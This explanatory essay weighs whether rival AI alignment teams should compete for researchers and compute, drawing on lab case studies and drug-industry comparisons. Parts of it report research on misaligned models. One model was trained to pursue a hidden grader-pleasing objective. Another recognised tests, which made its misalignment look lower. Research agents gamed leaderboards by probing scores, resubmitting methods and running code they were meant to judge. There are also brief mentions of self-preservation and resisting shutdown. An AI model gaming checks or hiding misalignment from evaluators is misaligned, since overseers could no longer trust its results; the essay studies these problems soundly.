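Safety teams in the same company draw on the same researchers, chips and unreleased models. The pool of researchers is small. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading AI companies.

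A company's own researchers can study a model before its release, but outside teams need the company's permission, even if they don't depend on it for funding. The UK AI Security Institute has tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published a rule for dividing researchers or computing power among their approaches. The Alignment Project publishes its grants, but these go to outside researchers, so they are little guide to how the institute divides its own staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that managers have limited control over researchers, who are "going to work on what they're going to work on" (quoted by Arb Research). Managers have more control over chips. At OpenAI they set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who need more between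 budgets can request what the company calls "flex" compute.

### Google DeepMind cuts its work on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up much of its main line of research, which was on sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that means little to people. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea a person could recognize, such as deception.

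The team tested whether these features were useful in practice for spotting harmful intent in users' requests. It was most interested in requests unlike the training data, because real attackers will try new wordings. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity to detect one thing. Because of this and related results, the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

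In December 2025 the team restated its aims in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, simple changes to the model's internal activity worked better than complicated methods, according to a summary of Nanda (2025) in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

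The team has since helped install the probes in Gemini to detect misuse. It also began investigating suspicious behavior case by case, and found that one model's apparent attempts to preserve itself came from ambiguous instructions.

No manager or rival team appears to have forced the decision. The researchers chose the test, published the bad result and moved to other work. The young drug companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied found it much harder to abandon a drug, but each had only one. Nanda's team could abandon a method and keep working on interpretability.

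However, a single practical task is a narrow test. A method that fails to detect harmful requests can still help researchers understand a model. The team released a new set of sparse autoencoders, which let outside researchers keep exploring that possibility, and Anthropic continued to trace the circuits inside its models. But Shah and Farquhar believe the team's change of direction strongly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. If they are right, one laboratory's judgment reduced the variety of work across the field, which would be harmful if that judgment was wrong.

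### OpenAI's promised 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that its new Superalignment team would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which looked like a ring-fenced budget.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to that amount. Its computing power came from the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more.

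The promise was also vague. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it might have owed the team 20 units every year or 20 units in total. Under the second reading, it could have supplied one unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team which reading was right.

The team's influence depended heavily on Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and board member, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever stopped working at the company. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the beginning.

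Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs in the company. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by stressing rigorous testing of models. That suggests a change in the kind of safety research they wanted, as well as the amount.

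OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then. The Next Web lists most of the changes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported one of them, and Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers the most recent dispute.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, about 25 people | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
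| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | OpenAI dissolved it when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, seven people | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | OpenAI placed them under Glaese; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it; OpenAI denies this |

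The Next Web calls OpenAI's Mission Alignment team the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission, which is different from researching how to control advanced AI. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at the end of 2025.

The dispute over Preparedness is partly about words. OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times likewise reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together.

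Few people seem to have lost their jobs in these changes. OpenAI moved the members of Superalignment and Mission Alignment to other teams, and Constantin found no sign of layoffs in Preparedness. But such a change removes a group with its own leader, who can ask for computing power and defend an unfashionable idea. No published account describes a review that found a team's approach had failed. Two of the teams ended when their leaders resigned, whereas Roberto Solari's research at GSK was to continue without him.

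Superalignment's research continued, partly at a competitor. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and Leike later worked on the same problem at Anthropic. Chugai's diabetes pill was similarly developed further at another company.

### Google merges its two AI laboratories

For nine years Google had an arrangement like Roche's. It bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and ran it separately from Google Brain, its own research group in California. Both did fundamental AI research, and each had its own leaders and culture. In April 2023, under pressure from OpenAI's success with ChatGPT, Google merged them into Google DeepMind. Google said a single team backed by its computing power would make faster progress.

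Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the merged laboratory, and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist. That arrangement lasted a little over three years. In August 2026, Dean left Google after 27 years and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control, according to *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* (Hsiao, 2026).

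Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of the laboratory and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

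The merger was meant to speed up AI development, and nobody has measured its effect on safety research. But it left Google with one research head instead of two, and so without the kind of second opinion that Schwan valued at Roche.

### An audit with four competing teams

Anthropic has organized a contest between safety teams in which the judges knew the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught a language model about flaws in the automated graders that developers use to train such models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model began to exploit others too. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the graders would reward.

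Four teams that didn't know this then examined the model. Three could study its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

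The result suggests that access matters a great deal, although only one team lacked it, and that team may have been weaker or less lucky. It also complicates the case against sparse autoencoders, which helped in this audit the same month Google DeepMind reduced its work on them. But the successful teams also had other evidence, so the contest can't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

GSK's investment boards had no such answer to check their choices against. The auditors also weren't competing for their next budget.

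### AI agents that work in parallel

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of AI agents did alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, reports the first, which took up the problem Superalignment had studied: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 1 meant it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

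Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel, each in an isolated computing environment. They posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. Two human researchers had scored 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents in the experiment improved much faster as a group, and finished with a higher score, when each received its own broad research direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few kinds of method. Dasgupta and Maskin described the same problem among human researchers, and nine copies of one model have even more in common than two human teams do.

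The second experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gives less support to assigned directions. Five agents at a time tried to correct one of ten faults in small models, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents again shared a forum and code, and a leaderboard ranked their methods. Giving the five agents different ideas, supplied by human researchers, did not improve the results, nor did exploring a wider range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. The agents had all read the same survey of earlier research, which may have led them quickly to methods that already worked.

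In a test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues also removed the forum where the agents read one another's results. The share of the problem the agents solved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This suggests sharing helped, but each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test of the literature survey, the agents scored 29.4% before the researchers removed anything. The two starting scores differ by about as much as the scores with and without the forum, so chance could explain the drop.

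Neither experiment tested competition for resources. In the second, every method got the same chip for about 30 minutes, regardless of its author's place on the leaderboard, so an agent that helped another did not lose computing time. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

The agents' successes have also been easier to repeat on small models than on large ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods from the first experiment on a model that Anthropic sells, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, an agent had more success with an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score after about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

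Both experiments used problems that a computer could score, and neither compared one theory of alignment with another. Adding an AI researcher to work on such problems has become cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher, though the $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips on which the agent tests its ideas.

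## Should rival alignment approaches compete for resources?

A laboratory with several alignment approaches can make the teams behind them compete for researchers and chips, guarantee each team a protected budget, or put everybody in a single team. People in AI safety have made arguments that favor each choice. Most of them were discussing how to do research rather than how to fund it, so they might not accept conclusions about budgets drawn from their arguments.

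### Three arguments from within AI safety

The best argument for a contest is that researchers can keep improving a method for a long time without finding out whether it is useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team believes it did this with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its time in 2024. It measured progress mainly by how accurately these networks could reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. The team now thinks it would have moved much faster if it had measured progress on practical tasks.

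The interpretability team now tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. It then looks for a task that could confirm its findings, and recommends moving on if there is none. It would judge more ambitious work, which tries to reverse-engineer whole models, by the same kind of result. A funding contest would also make a team's chips and staff depend on the results. The interpretability team doesn't propose that, and it cut back on its own method without such a threat, but a team with only one method might need more pressure.

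Test tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that flags a model only when it openly writes that it should lie, which could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that work judged by scores crowds out work that aims to understand models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the team's change of direction, but warns that the harder researchers try to do well on a task, the further the task may drift from the real goal. Researchers would presumably try even harder if their budgets depended on the task.

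Ring-fenced budgets make sense if nobody knows which approach will still work on much more capable models. Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) recommended that teams work from different assumptions, because this makes it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, but that he was still very worried about future ones. If an approach's success on current models is such weak evidence about later ones, that success is a poor reason to cut a rival's budget.

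Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in 2026, thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, a laboratory that relied only on its favorite approach would be at least as likely to fail as to succeed.

None of the three asks for guaranteed budgets, and Christiano's view could be a reason not to guarantee them. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution as they become more capable. If they do, protecting today's approaches may matter less than having people who can check the AI systems' work.

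The argument for a single team is that everyone who trains or monitors a model needs the same findings. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, writes that competing companies have social and legal reasons not to exchange details privately. They therefore learn about each other's safety methods mainly from publications, which she says rarely include enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. She wants companies and evaluators to publish more. One can infer from her argument that a laboratory should also avoid creating such barriers between its own teams.

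Wen and colleagues found some support for this when they built their team of AI research agents. They tried three ways for the agents to read one another's findings. Two relied on searching a central store. The third copied every finding into each agent's own workspace, and it worked best because the agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to look for. The researchers compared the methods in development runs and did not repeat the comparison at full scale. The result supports sharing findings rather than merging teams, since separate teams can put their notes in one place. Merging would also let teams share knowledge that people never write down, but it makes it easier for everyone to settle on the same idea.

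### Drugs get a trial, but alignment methods may not

Drug companies have to choose between research units before they run large trials, but they do eventually run them. An alignment method may never get a comparable test, because it has to work on models that don't exist yet, and because a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests fell to 0%, which might have looked like a success for whoever trained it, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. According to Google DeepMind, when researchers partly suppressed that ability by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

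In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked a more general question about the safety report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4: if the model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" The writer strongly doubted that the model was a serious danger, but said that very little of this doubt came from the report's evidence.

METR reached a similar conclusion about much newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. It called serious hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely". It gave four arguments for this, but said that two of them showed only that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong case, but the case is weaker if a single mistake could undermine them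 all. The report acknowledged one such possible mistake, that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have found stronger evidence in either direction.

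In a funding contest, a laboratory can't credit its alignment methods for a good safety record if its models were too weak to do much harm anyway. A drug company would have the same problem if its patients were all going to recover without treatment, so it gives some of them a placebo.

The tests that would be easiest to use in a contest are also among the least trusted. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) puts little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Cotra points out that a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on such benchmarks.

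Alignment researchers have one advantage over drug developers, which is speed. They can train a small model with and without a method and compare the two within days. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the AI agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practiced on. This was a meaningful test of whether the methods generalize, but the step from today's models to a superintelligence would be much larger.

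Quick tests are probably better at exposing a bad method than at identifying one that will last, but failing one doesn't always mean a method is bad. Wen and colleagues found that some kinds of method mostly failed on small models because the models weren't capable enough, and might work on larger ones. A contest held too early could eliminate such methods.

### Other differences from drug research

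A drug can earn money even if every other drug in the company fails, but safety methods often have to work together, so a method's individual score may be a poor guide to its value. For example, a laboratory might have a monitor that catches 90% of a model's harmful actions and be choosing between two others to add. The first catches 85%, but nearly all of these are actions that the existing monitor also catches, so the pair catches 91%. The second catches only 50%, but its misses are unrelated to the existing monitor's, so that pair catches 95%. A contest that scored the two candidates separately would pick the first, even though adding the second would catch more harmful actions.

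Dung and Mai (2025) make the same argument about research priorities in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They think a laboratory should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical, so it can't show how often the techniques would fail together.

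Some methods may also be hard to combine. Training on human feedback is easy to combine with interpretability and with using weak models to supervise strong ones. But training AI systems to debate each other assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models get most of their abilities before alignment training. Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals, would need new training methods and perhaps a new design. A laboratory might therefore have to choose between different ways of building a model, which is more like choosing between drugs for the same disease.

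Secrecy also does more harm in safety research than in drug development. If one GSK unit failed to warn another about a toxic compound, GSK would pay for most of the wasted work. If a safety team keeps quiet about a method that fails, other companies may rely on the same method, and people with no connection to any of these companies could suffer. Suppose a warning would save the team's own laboratory $5 million and four other developers $5 million each. The warning is worth $25 million in total, but a laboratory that considers only its own costs will count $5 million when it decides whether a contest is worth the secrecy.

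In an older example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to work on AI alignment, kept much of its research private. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls this understandable, but says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or why that had failed.

Safety organizations sometimes have good reasons for secrecy that a drug unit lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason might be about safety, business or both. A safety team competing for funds could give its colleagues a similar reason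 for secrecy, and a review panel would have trouble telling whether it was sincere.

AI safety also has far fewer experts than drug research. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic kind of interpretability that Nanda's team favors. A single GSK unit was about that size, and GSK had 38 of them. If a laboratory dismissed ten of these researchers after a bad review, the approach could lose between a sixth and a third of its researchers worldwide. It would also be hard to find qualified judges who had not worked with the competing researchers.

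But a shortage of experts is also an argument for stopping weak projects. Wen and colleagues say there are far more promising directions in alignment than people to pursue them, so every researcher who stays with a hopeless method is unavailable for a better one. The shortage is a good reason to be careful about dismissing researchers, but it doesn't justify continuing their weak projects.

### How accurate a review has to be

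A simple model shows when moving resources is worthwhile. Two approaches share a budget equally and together produce research worth *V* = 100. With the whole budget, the stronger approach would produce 120 and the weaker one 80, a difference of *D* = 40. After a review, a share *s* = 0.2 of the whole budget moves to the approach that appears to be winning, which then has 70% while the other has 30%.

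If the review picks the stronger approach, total output rises to 108. If it picks the weaker one, output falls to 92. When *q* is the chance that the review is right, the expected gain is:

*s* · *D* · (2*q* − 1)

The contest gains the laboratory 1.6 points if the review is right 60% of the time, and 4.8 points if it is right 80% of the time. Suppose the rivalry also makes the teams share less, which reduces their output by 2%, or about 2 points. The laboratory is then 0.4 points worse off with the less accurate review and 2.8 points better off with the more accurate one. The contest breaks even if the review is right 62.5% of the time.

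| Chance that the review is right | Net gain if it moves 20% of the budget | Net gain if it moves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 70% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that the teams stay just as secretive when they compete for less money, so the review has to be right 75% of the time to break even. If the loss from secrecy also halves, the break-even point stays at 62.5%. A small contest is therefore safer than a large one only if smaller stakes make the teams more willing to help each other.

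Preparing for a review also takes time. If everyone spends one of their 46 working weeks each year on it, the laboratory loses another 2.2% of its output, which is more than it loses from secrecy.

An accurate review of today's results may still be a poor guide to the future. Suppose it picks the better approach for current models 80% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that the ranking reverses for stronger ones. The review would then be right about the stronger models only 62% of the time, just below the break-even point. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how well such rankings carry over.

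The formula also assumes constant returns, meaning that each extra dollar or chip is as useful to an approach as the last. In practice, the loser may have to give up good projects while the winner spends the money on its second-best ideas. If this lowers the result by 3 points whichever approach wins, a correct decision gains 5 points and a mistake loses 11. Even a review that is right 80% of the time then gains only 1.8 points on average, which is less than the loss from secrecy.

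Returns might also increase with resources, because a half-finished alignment method may be useless. If concentrating resources adds 3 points whichever approach gets more, the laboratory would gain by picking an approach at random and giving it more, even after losing 2 points from secrecy. That would be a good argument for concentrating resources, but not for holding a contest.

The model also leaves out the value of keeping a second approach in case the first fails. It counts only the total output of both approaches. If a laboratory mainly needs at least one approach to work, the weaker one is worth more than its output suggests, and a review has to be more accurate to justify cutting it.

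### When AI agents make a second attempt cheap

The first Anthropic experiment spent $18,000 on 800 hours of AI agents' work, or roughly $22 an hour. A human researcher at $150 an hour would cost $270,000 for 1,800 hours, enough to pay for 15 such experiments. At these prices, a laboratory can afford to keep trying an unpopular idea for years without making it compete for resources.

The savings apply mostly to problems that a computer can score. Wen and colleagues hope to give these problems to agents so that people have more time for vaguer, riskier work that depends on human judgment. They expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. Teams would then compete mostly for people who can design tests and check results, and for chips to run experiments on large models.

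When attempts take little effort, the tests also need to be harder to game. The agents could request a score as often as they liked, and they worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming problems, they ran code that they were supposed to judge without running it. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours.

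Luck also becomes a bigger problem. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test, a team that tries one will rarely be misled, but a team that tries 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one pass. The laboratory can catch most of these false positives by retesting the apparent winners on new data, but it has to keep that data away from the agents.

AI agents could also give some approaches an unfair advantage in a contest. Anthropic compared its agents with 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods but couldn't test and improve them. On deception, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. An approach whose problems can be scored automatically can benefit from thousands of hours of work by agents. A team of theorists may have no such problems, so it would seem to fall behind even if its ideas were just as good.

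### A mixed arrangement

A laboratory can use more than one of the three arrangements. For example, it might guarantee teams 85% of the budget, let them compete for 10%, and spend the other 5% on tests and tools that everyone uses. This proposal is based on the experience of drug companies and AI laboratories, but it isn't an established practice.

The guaranteed base should last two or three years and cover chips as well as salaries. The laboratory should publish each quarter's amount internally so that people don't have to argue about what it promised, as they did at OpenAI. If the base is a fixed number of chips, it can become a token amount. A team that starts with 10% of the laboratory's computing power will have about 1% after two years if the total triples every year. A fixed percentage avoids this but may give a small team more chips than it can use. A guaranteed base can also keep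 people working on a method they would otherwise have abandoned.

Teams would compete for the other 10% once a year, with short applications and extra credit for joint bids. The money should go to specific projects, so that losing a bid doesn't threaten a team's existence. Even so, people may treat the result as a judgment of their whole approach, and the best researchers may start moving to the winning teams. The prize may also be too small to change anyone's plans, in which case the contest would only add paperwork.

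Outsiders should set the common tests. In her essay, Cotra says that outside scientists have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than employees do from faster progress. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wants the world to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, and a laboratory could apply the same principle to its own teams. The testers could hide a known fault in a model, as Anthropic did in its auditing contest, and change the fault each year. They should also measure how much each method adds to those already in use, because scoring methods separately can reward duplication.

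Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out requirements for evaluators, including knowing how tests can go wrong and owning no shares in the company. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. But outside evaluators still depend on the company for that access, and they may become reluctant to embarrass it. Artificial faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Teams will prepare for a test once they know what kind to expect, whoever sets it.

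Giving people credit for helping other teams would make up for some of the secrecy that even a small contest causes. GSK gave units credit when another unit took up their molecules, but a warning is harder to trace than a molecule. A laboratory could ask each team to name the people who had saved it time, including those who had told it about a failed experiment. AI agents make this easier because, as Wen and colleagues point out, they record their failures automatically. However, friends may name each other, and people may spend time on help that others notice and neglect dull work, such as maintaining shared software.

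Finally, the laboratory needs a rule for closing a team. Before work begins, the team and the outside testers should agree on what result would count against the team's main idea, and on how capable a model has to be for the test to be fair. If the idea fails, the team would have six months to publish what it learned, and its members could then move to other teams with at least a year's guaranteed pay. Google DeepMind found that its interpretability researchers' skills were useful on problems outside their original field, which suggests such moves can work.

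The laboratory should also keep the team's code and perhaps one or two people who know how to use it. Dung and Mai recommend holding some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if future models began to resist being shut down, a laboratory might want to switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

This rule could fail if the agreed test never happens, or if the team always finds a reason why the model wasn't capable enough. A manager might also use a reorganization to close the team before the test. Even with a job guarantee, researchers who believe strongly in an approach may leave to continue it at another laboratory, which would be a loss for their employer but possibly not for anyone else.
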